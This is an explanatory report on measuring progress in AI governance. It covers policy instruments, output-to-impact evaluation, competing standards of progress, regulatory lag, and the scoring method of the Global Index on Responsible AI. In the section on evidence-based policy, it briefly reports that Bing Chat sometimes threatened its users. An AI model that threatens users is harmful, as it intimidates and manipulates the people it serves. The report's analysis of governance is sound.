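# Can progress in AI governance be measured? Indicators of policy maturity and the record of early efforts

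## What is AI governance, and what has been tried so far?

AI governance is the set of laws, orders, standards, institutions and promises through which governments, companies and other organisations try to shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). It is broader than regulation because it includes voluntary technical standards and companies' promises to test their own models, as well as statutes backed by fines. Much of the recent activity concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

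The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Initiatives in AI Governance* arranges the available tools on a scale from control to choice. Legislation, inspection and mandatory reporting are at the control end, financial tools such as taxes, subsidies and government purchasing are in the middle, and standards, non-binding guidance and voluntary programmes are at the choice end. Most countries use several at once, and one tool cannot simply replace another. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that a strategy can allocate money without giving affected people any right they can enforce, and that voluntary guidance can describe good practice in more detail than a law but carry no penalty.

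### The main instruments

Most AI governance efforts so far have used six kinds of instrument. Only some of these are binding, meaning that they create legal duties.

| Instrument | Who can make it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A company or a state, often at a government's invitation | Nobody in law | The maker withdraws it, rewrites it or stops keeping it |
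| Executive order | The US president | Federal agencies | A president revokes it, a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it |
| Bill | A member of a legislature | Nobody | It becomes law, fails or lapses with the legislature's term |
| Statute | A legislature, usually with the executive's signature | Everyone its text covers | The legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down or it reaches an expiry date |
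| Standard | A standards body or a government institute | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | The body revises or withdraws it |
| Guidance | A government agency or regulator | Usually nobody | The agency replaces or withdraws it |

Voluntary commitments can be quite detailed, and the parties can add terms later. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden White House that they would have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and develop ways of identifying AI-generated sound and images. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien) summarises these promises. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with the Trump administration that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight,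 according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord contained no dates, but in December the companies agreed to some, including 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor, and the pledges remained voluntary, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is typical in form. It gives the Treasury secretary 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It gives several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to certain frontier models, for up to 30 days before a planned release to other trusted partners.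 Under the order's terms, that section cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The work depends on funding from Congress, and nobody gains a right to enforce the order in court.

US executive orders on AI cover a wide range of subjects. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists one from July 2025 on ideological bias in the models that federal agencies use, and one from December 2025 on differences between state AI laws. According to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), another order, dated 29 September 2026, makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents.

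A bill is a proposed statute. In the US Congress, a bill normally goes through a committee before the full House or Senate votes on it. Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it unless Congress overrides a veto. Many bills do not complete these steps. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026 and that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. A bill that has not passed lapses when the two-year Congress ends, next on 3 January 2027, and a sponsor who wants to continue must reintroduce it.

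The European Union's nearest equivalent of a statute is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The European Commission proposes it, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, adopt it. The EU AI Act took this route. A statute or regulation may take effect in stages, and lawmakers can change the schedule partway through. In June 2026 the Parliament adopted a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). Regulation 2026/1744 delayed the main duties for one large group of high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The United States has no comprehensive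 federal AI statute, and many of its binding rules for particular uses come from the states.

A standard sets out a method or level of performance that a product or organisation can be checked against, while guidance explains how an agency interprets the law or what it considers good practice. The terms are used loosely, and the AI Risk Management Framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has features of both. Following it is voluntary, but a government could make it a condition of selling to the state, and suppliers would then have a contractual duty to follow it. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, rights groups, investors and academics, cites Australia's AI Ethics Principles as an example of non-binding guidance. It also mentions the EU's code of practice on AI, a voluntary text that complements the binding AI Act.

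### From output to impact

Laws, strategies, orders and published promises are outputs of governance. Implementation means putting them into practice, for example by issuing rules, hiring staff or conducting inspections. An outcome is a change in the behavior of the people or organizations an output addresses, and an impact is the resulting change in harm or benefit to people.

Suppose a legislature passes a law that requires developers of frontier models to test whether each model can help a novice break into computer networks, and to send the results to a new Testing Office 30 days before release. The Office can fine a developer that skips the test. Five companies are large enough to fall under the law.

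At the output stage, an observer would record the dates of passage and effect, the companies covered and the size of the fine, all of which are in public documents. Policy databases hold records of this kind. For example, AGORA's entry on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the dates of proposal and enactment, the issuing body and a short summary.

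To assess implementation, the observer would check budgets, staff lists and the Office's own reports. Suppose the legislature funded 40 posts and the Office had filled 22 of them after a year. It published its test procedure five months late, inspected two of the five companies and fined nobody.

The outcome is harder to observe because the companies hold much of the evidence. Suppose three of the five already ran such tests before the law, and now all five do. Suppose also that one company delayed a release for six weeks to fix a flaw the test revealed, while another moved staff from a different kind of safety testing to meet the new duty. Moving staff is also a change in conduct, though not one the legislature wanted. Sending a report to the Office counts as conduct too, but it is weak evidence of change if the company would have run the same test anyway.

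To record the law's impact, the observer would need to know how many break-ins involved one of these models, how much they cost the victims, and how both figures changed after the law. But few victims can tell which tools an intruder used. The observer would also have to count what people lost because of the law, such as six weeks without a useful product or higher prices to cover testing. If break-ins fell by a tenth in the following year, the law might be the reason, but so might better-maintained software or the arrest of a prolific gang.

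The chain differs slightly for other instruments. An executive order binds the same agencies that carry it out, so their work on its tasks is implementation. The outcome is a change in what companies do, or in how agencies themselves use AI. A voluntary commitment applies to the company that makes it. Hiring an auditor is an implementation step, and whatever the company does differently because of the audit is an outcome.

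Much of this vocabulary comes from the evaluation of foreign aid. OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) notes that its use has since spread to domestic policy. Evaluators have never fully agreed on the terms. *Outcomes and Impacts of Development Interventions*, an article that compares different institutions' definitions, identifies 16 distinct elements in them. In the OECD's *評価関連用語* (2003), a Japanese edition of its 2002 glossary of evaluation terms, an outcome may be either a likely or an achieved effect of an output. The definition given above is narrower because it counts only achieved effects, so the testing law has no outcome until some company behaves differently.

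### Terms of measurement

An indicator is a recorded fact or number that stands in for something harder to observe. In the invented case, the Testing Office has filled 22 of its 40 posts, and this share, 0.55, could serve as an indicator of implementation.

A composite index is a single score made by scaling, weighting and combining several indicators. If the country scores 1 for having passed the law, 0.55 for staffing and 0.4 for inspecting two of five companies, and the three scores have equal weight, the index is their average, 0.65.

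An indicator is valid if it measures what its makers claim it measures. The staffing figure may be a valid measure of how many people work at the Office but a poor measure of whether they know how to test a model.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the measure. Three of the five companies were testing before the law existed, so the law can be credited with getting at most the other two to start, and only if they would not have done so on their own.

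Durability is whether a measure survives a change of government, a court case or a company's change of mind. It resembles "sustainability", one of the five criteria for judging aid that the OECD's Development Assistance Committee first set out in 1991, according to the OECD's *Better Criteria for Better Evaluation*.

Policy maturity is how far a jurisdiction has moved from stated aims to working, resourced and enforced rules. A country with a strategy but no budget is at an early stage, while one whose inspectors visit companies and act on what they find is much further along.

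### A short chronology

- 2021: The European Commission proposes the regulation that becomes the EU AI Act.
- 21 July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on safety, security and trust.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which directs federal agencies to act on AI safety, security and civil rights.
- 1–2 November 2023: At a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the EU endorse a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
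- 17 May 2024: Colorado's governor signs a law on AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring and lending.
- 21 May 2024: At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promise to publish safety frameworks, policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards.
- 1 August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force, with its first bans applying from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025.
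- 29 September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, under which large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, which places similar duties on large developers.
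- December 2025: President Trump signs the order on differences between state AI laws.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on cyber defence and voluntary government access to frontier models before release.
- June 2026: The European Parliament adopts the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act.
- 29 September 2026: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX sign the voluntary accord with the Trump administration.
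- 4 December 2026: Three frontier AI proposals are on the table in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

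## What would count as progress in AI governance?

Policy maturity differs from progress, because a government can pass, staff and enforce an AI law that many of its citizens think it should not have passed. Measuring progress also requires saying what governance is for. People who work on AI policy give at least five answers: governance should protect people's rights, lower the risk of severe harm from frontier AI, leave developers free to innovate, build the capacity to learn and act later, or keep pace with the technology. One person can hold several of these standards, and many disputes are about which should come first.

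### Five standards

Civil liberties groups judge governance by what it does for people subject to automated decisions. Akselrod and Venzke, lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describe people who miss out on a job because software ranked them below an equally qualified applicant, or lose benefits because of a mistaken fraud flag. Their best argument is that these harms are already happening, so the case for a remedy does not depend on a forecast.

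*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) turns the rights standard into a test that a reader can apply to documents. The test is whether a person can find out that AI influenced a decision, challenge the decision and have it corrected. The paper also distinguishes a duty on an agency from a right that a person can invoke. For example, North Carolina's framework for its own AI systems directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but it creates no enforceable right.

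Other people worry most about severe harm from frontier AI, such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons or a loss of human control over AI systems. They would count a measure as progress if it made such an event less likely or less deadly. Supporters of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, relied on this standard. The case for acting early is that a rare disaster leaves no record until it happens. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after nine successful missions. Those successes were one reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

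Under the innovation standard, removing a rule is progress if the rule does more harm than it prevents. The Trump administration and many technology investors hold this view. Casado (2024) argues for it in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. He is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a financial stake in the answer. He notes that policies governments have developed over decades already cover every computer system, including AI. He adds that many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models have been in use for years with little effect on the threats people face. He also cites cars that drive more safely than humans and software that diagnoses better than doctors. If he is right about those benefits, a rule that delays them also harms people, although nobody can identify the patients whom a delayed product would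 have saved.

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, two professors who study technology regulation, care most about whether governments can learn. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, they recall that authorities in the early days of steam trains feared passengers would die from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, but neglected the far greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. Early AI rules could aim at the wrong problem in the same way. But Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser also reject waiting, because a decision not to act shapes how society develops too. They want governments to make rules, gather evidence and revise the rules as they learn, so an amendment to the EU AI Act could be a sign of progress. On this view, a new testing body or a duty to report incidents is progress even before it prevents any harm.

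Legal scholars often call the gap between a technology and its rules the "pacing problem". People who judge governance by pace want that gap to shrink, because rules written for older systems may miss what current ones can do. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which calls for early warning systems "as soon as possible". They expect much more powerful and risky models in the near future and think early detection would give society more time to respond.

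### The revocation of Executive Order 14110

The five standards lead to different judgements of the same event. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 actions revoked that day. The opening section gives reasons concerning diversity programmes, borders, climate policy and regulation in general, but none specific to AI. Reasons specific to AI came three days later in a second order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which treats certain existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and tells officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order.

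The revocation was progress by the innovation standard. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) says Biden's order had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies. The R Street Institute's *Trump's New AI Executive Order Begins Undoing Biden's Bureaucratic Mess* praises the administration for hitting "the reset button".

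It is less clear how much burden companies shed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) replied that there was no evidence that basic transparency and reporting had slowed the spread of AI. The best-known requirement on developers was a duty to report on their frontier models. The Commerce Department proposed it in September 2024, but the Biden administration left office before finalizing it, according to Robusto's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*. Companies may have gained from no longer expecting the rule, but they had not yet had to comply with it.

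By the rights standard, the revocation was a setback, and Akselrod and Venzke called the wider rollback "a grave mistake". Much of their concern was about guidance for federal agencies. One Biden-era directive required agencies to show that their AI tools were not harming the public, or to stop using them (Fortune, 2025). The Trump administration replaced that guidance in April 2025. The ACLU found that the new version kept monitoring, appeals and human oversight but dropped express notice of adverse actions by AI systems. It also dropped the requirement to let people opt out, as Gaikwad and colleagues note. A person could still appeal, but might never learn that AI had played a part in the decision. This is a loss, though a narrower one than critics feared in January.

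The revocation also counts as a setback under the severe-risk standard, but the size of the setback is uncertain. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) describes it as a reversal of the government's work on infrastructure for testing frontier models. Yet the US AI Safety Institute, the main federal body for such testing, survived because it rested on older powers of the Commerce Department, as Robusto explains. The clearest loss was the presidential instruction behind the reporting rule, which would have given officials the results of developers' red-teaming.

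Losing that information also set back the government's capacity to learn. The January order directed officials to review old policies for actions that conflicted with the goal of American dominance in AI. The government could have learned from that review if the order had also required officials to find out which actions had worked.

The revocation of Biden's order is hardest to judge by the pace standard. It left fewer federal measures in place while models kept improving, which most people who worry about pace would call a setback. Someone who thought the order was already out of date could see its quick removal as a way of catching up. Choosing between these readings requires knowing which rules the country needs, which can't be learned from a measure of speed.

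### Should evidence come before rules?

Some of the disagreement about the revocation is over who bears the burden of proof. In an article published on 24 September 2024, five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Bommasani and colleagues argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard. They warned that major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

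They also asked researchers to study marginal risk, which is the risk that an AI model adds beyond existing technologies such as search engines. If a model gives a user instructions for making a weapon, but the user could have found them online just as easily, the marginal risk is close to zero. A law aimed at the model would then impose burdens and prevent very little harm.

Newsom made a related argument in his veto message, saying that California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Casado went further that December, writing that governments should not depart from existing regulation until they understand the marginal risks. He cites Bommasani and colleagues in support, but they had not gone that far. They backed more transparency about advanced models, suggested that a registry of capable models might help, and wanted a system for reporting harmful events after release.

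Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, noted a sudden increase in calls for evidence-based policy during this debate, and that many of the people making them already doubted that AI could ever cause a catastrophe. Casper and colleagues have a similar suspicion and compare some of the rhetoric to the tobacco industry's requests for more research in the 1960s. They also report that five of the seventeen people who signed the Bommasani article had industry ties that the article did not disclose. These ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they do not make its argument wrong.

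Their more important reply is that a government that waits for evidence of risk may be waiting for documents that developers have good reasons not to produce. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, and no rule required one. Companies also have a legal incentive not to write dangers down, because a plaintiff's lawyer may later use an engineer's worried email in court.

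Casper and colleagues conclude that the right response to limited scientific understanding depends on the type of rule. A substantive rule limits what developers can do with their systems, while a process rule governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the less a government knows, the more it stands to gain from making developers record and share information.

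Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for rules of this kind, including registering frontier models, assessing their risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting employees who report violations. In February 2025 they checked seven jurisdictions against the list. The EU fully met nine goals and partly met five. The United States fully met one, by having a government AI institute, and had partial proposals for two more, on registering models and reporting computing power. The researchers thought the revocation of Biden's order might permanently stall the Commerce Department's proposal on both. Their comparison measures output, since it covers rules and institutions on paper, and a country could meet all 15 goals even if no official read the reports.

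Their case seems strong for cheap requirements such as registration. If a threshold based on cost or computing power catches the wrong company, the company does some unnecessary paperwork. But the same list includes requiring independent risk assessments and letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers. These could be expensive, especially for a company facing a lawsuit, and Casper and colleagues give no estimate. They answer that major developers have already promised to assess risks, but that is less reassuring for smaller companies that have not.

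Critics also fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues respond that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers to act, which is how evidence-based policy should work. A supporter of the innovation standard could still object that legislators sometimes overreact to alarming reports.

The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests, since both want more transparency and some form of incident reporting. California has moved towards this common ground. Newsom commissioned an expert study after his veto, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a broad definition of evidence that includes modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harm. The publication and reporting duties in SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, are process rules in Casper and colleagues' sense. The two sides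 still disagree, mainly about substantive rules, such as a power to block a model's release, and about how much evidence a government needs before imposing them.

### How far do rules lag behind the technology?

Pace is the easiest of the five standards to quantify. The table shows the number of full months from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 to several later events.

| Event | Date | Months after GPT-4 |
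|---|---|---|
| Seven companies make commitments to the White House | 21 July 2023 | 4 |
| President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 7 |
| The EU AI Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 16 |
| EU duties on general-purpose models begin to apply | 2 August 2025 | 28 |
| The European Commission's power to fine providers of these models begins | 2 August 2026 | 40 |
| EU deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 52 |

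The last two dates come from the Act's original timetable. The 16-month delay that EU lawmakers adopted in 2026 applies to high-risk systems, so it does not lengthen either count.

Anyone can check these figures against the dates, which makes them more reliable than a score based on expert opinion. But they depend on the choice of end point. The EU's lag is 28 months if it ends when legal duties begin to apply, and 40 months if it ends when a regulator can impose fines. For a model as old as GPT-4, whose provider had extra time to comply, it is 52 months.

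The starting point matters just as much. The EU's duties came about five years after OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020. But the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before GPT-4, so the EU was early if measured against that model.

However, the 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, as such models became more important. If the EU had adopted the first draft quickly, the measured lag would have been much shorter, but the law would have had a large gap. Legislators spent part of the delay learning, and a count of months cannot separate that time from time they wasted.

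A policy adopted quickly may also be short-lived. Biden signed his executive order 21 months before the EU's binding duties on frontier developers took effect in August 2025, but Trump had revoked it by then. The United States had no comparable federal law at that point, yet it would rank well ahead of the EU on time to first action alone.

Finally, the amount of technical change in a month varies. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the EU's duties began to apply. If models improve twice as fast in the next few years, a lag of 28 months will leave the rules twice as far behind. Counting what happened during the lag, such as serious incidents that a duty would have covered, would be more informative. But for most of the period in the table, no general law required developers to report such incidents, so the count would be incomplete for the reason Casper and colleagues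 give.

### What could data settle?

Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers could check. They could ask companies how many staff hours a reporting duty takes, and compare the safety information that developers publish before and after a disclosure law. They could track how many people who receive notice of an AI decision challenge it successfully. To test marginal risk, they could give one group of novices an AI model and another only a search engine, then compare how well each group does on a harmless substitute for a dangerous task. These results would show whether process rules burden companies as little as Casper and colleagues believe, and whether Casado is right that AI adds little to existing threats.

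The probability of a disaster is a factual question too, but there may not be enough data to answer it in time. Suppose one expert thinks that a certain kind of AI disaster has a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 5,000. If the chance stays the same from year to year, the probability of ten years without a disaster is about 82% (0.98^10) if the first expert is right and about 99.8% if the second is. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be only slightly more likely under the second view than the first, and would give the experts little reason to change their minds. Their disagreement matters for policy, because a rule that is well worth its cost if the chance is 1 in 50 may be a waste of money if it is 1 in 5,000.

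Tests and simulations can narrow this range, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests, but they rely on assumptions that people also dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, doubt that anyone can meaningfully estimate the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI, because there are no past data to check the estimate against.

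Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same data. Some people think a person has a right to know when AI helped to decide their case, even if knowing never changes the result. Others would give up that notice for a faster and cheaper service. People also differ on how much growth they would sacrifice to avoid a small chance of mass death, and on whether the developer or the government should bear the burden of proof while the evidence is limited. Combining the five standards into a single score also requires a value judgement about how much each one counts.

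## How do country indexes turn AI policy into a score?

Several organisations publish indexes that give each country a single score for its AI policy, so they have to decide how much weight to give a right to appeal relative to a testing body or a training programme. The Global Index on Responsible AI is a good one to examine because its publisher, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, has released the formulas, the scoring script and the results for every country. The index's second edition came out in 2026.

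### What the researchers collect

For the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), a network of more than 160 people looked for public evidence of what the governments of 135 countries and jurisdictions had done about AI between 1 November 2023 and 30 September 2025. They assessed 376 "frameworks", the index's word for laws, policies, strategies, white papers and guidelines. They also assessed 828 government initiatives, such as training programmes and oversight bodies, and 615 initiatives by civil society organisations. A coordinator or supervisor, an independent reviewer and a central data team then checked the submissions.

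The index has 38 indicators. Seventeen cover policy topics such as children's rights, human oversight and public procurement, and five cover the involvement of civil society. Another 15 describe general conditions in a country, such as the rule of law, and come from existing datasets. The last indicator records whether the government itself uses AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to rights or democracy.

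The topics reflect a commitment to human rights and draw on a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from the UN agency UNESCO. A high score therefore mostly means progress as civil liberties groups define it. A general law counts only where it addresses AI's implications for the topic, so a government gets no points for deciding, as Casado argues, that existing law already covers AI.

The index counts only national and federal measures and international rules that bind a country directly, such as EU regulations. Colorado's 2024 law on automated decisions therefore adds nothing to the US score. The index also does not cover the conduct of AI companies.

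### Points for a single policy topic

Each of the 17 policy topics has the same basic formula:

policy score = frameworks (0 to 16) + initiatives (0 to 6)

The maximum is 22. A framework earns its 16 points from five components.

| Component | Points |
|---|---|
| Type of document | 12 for a binding law, 7 for a guideline, 1 for a draft |
| Scope | 1 if it applies across sectors |
| Consultation | 1 if the government consulted stakeholders |
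| Operational provisions | 0 to 1, for naming an implementing body, a plan, a budget and monitoring |
| Coverage of the topic | 0 to 1, depending on how many listed elements it addresses |

For laws, the point for operational provisions depends only on the implementing body and monitoring. Guidelines cannot earn points for operational provisions or consultation. A framework that exempts defence and security loses a tenth of its points. For most topics, if a country has only one framework and it applies only to the state or only to non-state actors, that framework loses half its points.

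Researchers record up to three initiatives for each framework, and each initiative is worth two points. If a country has two frameworks on a topic, the one with more initiatives determines the initiatives score.

Suppose two countries act on human oversight of AI. The first consults widely and passes a binding law that covers the whole economy and every element on the list. But the law names no body to carry it out and requires no monitoring, and the government takes no further action. The second publishes a voluntary guideline that also covers every sector and every element, and follows it with three initiatives.

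| | Binding law, no implementation | Guideline, three initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Type of document | 12 | 7 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 |
| Consultation | 1 | Not available |
| Operational provisions | 0 | Not available |
| Coverage | 1 | 1 |
| Initiatives | 0 | 6 |
| Total out of 22 | 15 | 15 |

Both countries get 15 out of 22, or about 68 out of 100. Equal scores are reasonable in that a law nobody carries out may do no more good than guidance with active programmes behind it, and Adeleke and colleagues wanted the second edition to give more attention to implementation. But the two countries have different problems, which the score does not show. The difference also matters to people whom an AI system has treated badly, because they may be able to rely on the law in court but cannot enforce the guideline.

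The formula counts initiatives without weighing them, so a training workshop earns two points, the same as an independent oversight body with power to investigate. Where the scale separates binding from non-binding texts of the same type, legal force adds only one point. Most of a law's advantage over a guideline comes from the type of document.

When a country has two frameworks on a topic, the formula averages their scores. Suppose the first country adds the second country's guideline to its law, and the researchers record both. Its frameworks score falls from 15 to 12, the average of 15 and 9, although nobody has lost any protection. If the law had applied only to government agencies, it would have scored 7.5 on its own, because a rule halves the score of a single framework with partial reach. That rule does not apply to pairs, so adding the same guideline would raise the score from 7.5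 to 12. Adeleke and colleagues explain the averaging by assuming that the two frameworks complement each other, but that seems a better reason to add their strengths than to average them.

The formula also doesn't account for when legal duties take effect. According to the report on the results, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), the researchers accepted the EU AI Act and two other EU regulations as binding frameworks on ten of the 17 topics. Member states therefore received credit for binding law, even though the Act's main duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply when the study period ended in September 2025.

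### From 17 topics to one number

The next step is to put everything on a scale from 0 to 100. For policy topics this means dividing by 22. The index then groups its indicators into five dimensions. One is called ethics and sustainability, and the others deal with inclusion, work and skills, safety, and the government's own use of AI in public services. Each dimension has a score for policy, one for civil society and one for what the index calls enabling conditions. Each dimension counts equally, and the weights within it give this total:

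raw score = 0.6 × policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × enabling conditions

Norway, which ranks first, scores 71.2 for policy, 42.9 for civil society and 94.1 for enabling conditions. Its total is 42.7 + 4.3 + 28.2, or about 75.3 after rounding.

The civil society score depends on how many initiatives organisations run and how many topics each one addresses. In the public services dimension, it depends instead on whether the government lets such organisations take part in AI policy. Enabling conditions include cybersecurity, labour rights, the gender gap in mobile internet use and the share of electricity from low-carbon sources. The worst country in the sample gets 0 on each of these and the best gets 100, so a change in one country can alter another's score.

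The formula allows a simple calculation of how much each kind of evidence can contribute.

| Evidence | Maximum contribution to a score of 100 | Place on the chain from output to impact |
|---|---|---|
| Texts of laws, strategies and guidelines | 43.6 | Output |
| Government initiatives | 16.4 | Implementation |
| Civil society engagement | 10 | Mostly outside the chain |
| Enabling conditions | 30 | Outside the chain |

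Documents can therefore contribute more than two and a half times as much as initiatives. The enabling conditions are outside the chain because AI policy did not produce them. Norway, for example, had hydroelectric dams and strong courts long before it had an AI strategy. Including such conditions makes the total a poor measure of what a government has done about AI, but it makes sense if the aim is to describe how well a country could protect people, since a right of appeal is of little use without independent judges.

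Countries with very different policy scores can have almost the same overall score. South Africa (29.7 points) and Libya (29.2) are neighbours in the ranking, but Libya's policy score is 32.0, almost three times South Africa's 10.8. South Africa makes up the difference through stronger enabling conditions (62.7 against 32.5) and a much more active civil society (43.7 against 2.9). Kosovo has a policy score of zero and still gets 18.6 overall, nearly all of it from enabling conditions.

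Some weights result from how many indicators a dimension happens to have. Human oversight of AI is one of four policy topics in ethics and sustainability, so it determines 3% of the raw score (0.6 × 1/4 × 1/5). Low-carbon electricity also determines 3%, because it is one of two enabling conditions in the same dimension (0.3 × 1/2 × 1/5).

Implementing any single law therefore also barely changes the total. The 15 points in the worked example add about 2.0 to either country's score. If the first country then amended its law to name an inspectorate and require monitoring, set up the inspectorate and ran two more programmes, it would reach the maximum of 22 for human oversight. Its overall score would rise by only about one more point. For a particular law, the evidence that the publisher makes available on that topic is more useful than the total.

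The weights date from the first edition, when the core team divided 100 points among the parts of the index, giving 80 to government frameworks and actions and 20 to non-state actors. The second edition keeps what Adeleke and colleagues call the core assumption, that government policy is the main driver of responsible AI outcomes. Civil society has only 10%, partly because the data on it vary widely between countries. The assumption about government policy may be right, but the index cannot be evidence for it because the weights already depend on it.

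### The penalty for government misuse

The final step is a penalty for governments that use AI in ways the index considers unacceptable. Researchers looked for credible public evidence in seven categories:

- mass biometric surveillance
- misuse in criminal justice and policing
- social scoring
- cyberattacks
- disinformation or influence operations
- AI weapons or the use of AI in armed conflict
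- discriminatory public services

The researchers could record one case per category. A case in one category reduces a country's score by 4%, cases in two categories by 7%, in three by 9%, and in four or more by 10%. They found at least one case in 35 countries, and no country had more than four.

The penalty is the only part of the index that records harmful conduct, and it changed which country ranked first. The Netherlands had the highest raw score, 77.2, followed by France with 75.6. The penalty lowered their scores to 69.5 and 70.3, and the published figures imply four recorded categories for the Netherlands and two for France. Norway had no penalty and moved from third place to first.

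The Dutch government may not actually misuse AI more than most. The same calculation implies only one recorded category for Myanmar, where the army held power throughout the study period. Journalists, courts and auditors can expose a harmful system more easily in the Netherlands than in Myanmar. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this detection bias but defend the indicator, arguing that responsible government includes not using AI to harm people. That seems right, but a count of documented cases partly measures how well a country documents its government's behaviour.

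The penalty does not depend on severity either. A government that runs ten mass biometric surveillance systems is penalized for one category and loses 4% of its score. Because the reduction is proportional, countries with higher scores lose more points. The Netherlands and China are each penalized for four categories, but the Netherlands loses 7.7 points and China loses 4.8. Adams and colleagues accept that a country engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well.

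### What the 2026 edition found

Adams and colleagues count 128 of the 135 countries as having some form of commitment to responsible AI, while a foreword to their report gives 126. Some of these commitments are presumably only drafts or initiatives without a framework, since 31 countries have no adopted framework on any of the 17 topics. On average, a country has a framework on 42% of the topics and scores about 35 out of 100.

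Adams and colleagues treat each pairing of a country and a topic as one case. Their finding most relevant to policy maturity is that 55% of cases with an active framework showed evidence of implementation. The share was 66% in the Global North and 45% in the Global South. The index uses these terms for developed and developing economies, as classified by the United Nations.

The 55% could overstate how much governments carry out, because a single initiative is enough for a case to count and many of the initiatives were modest. Seventy countries supported a framework with training courses or workshops, but only 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. The figure could also be too low, because an agency may enforce a rule every week and publish nothing about it. It is best read as the share of cases in which a researcher could find some public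 sign of activity.

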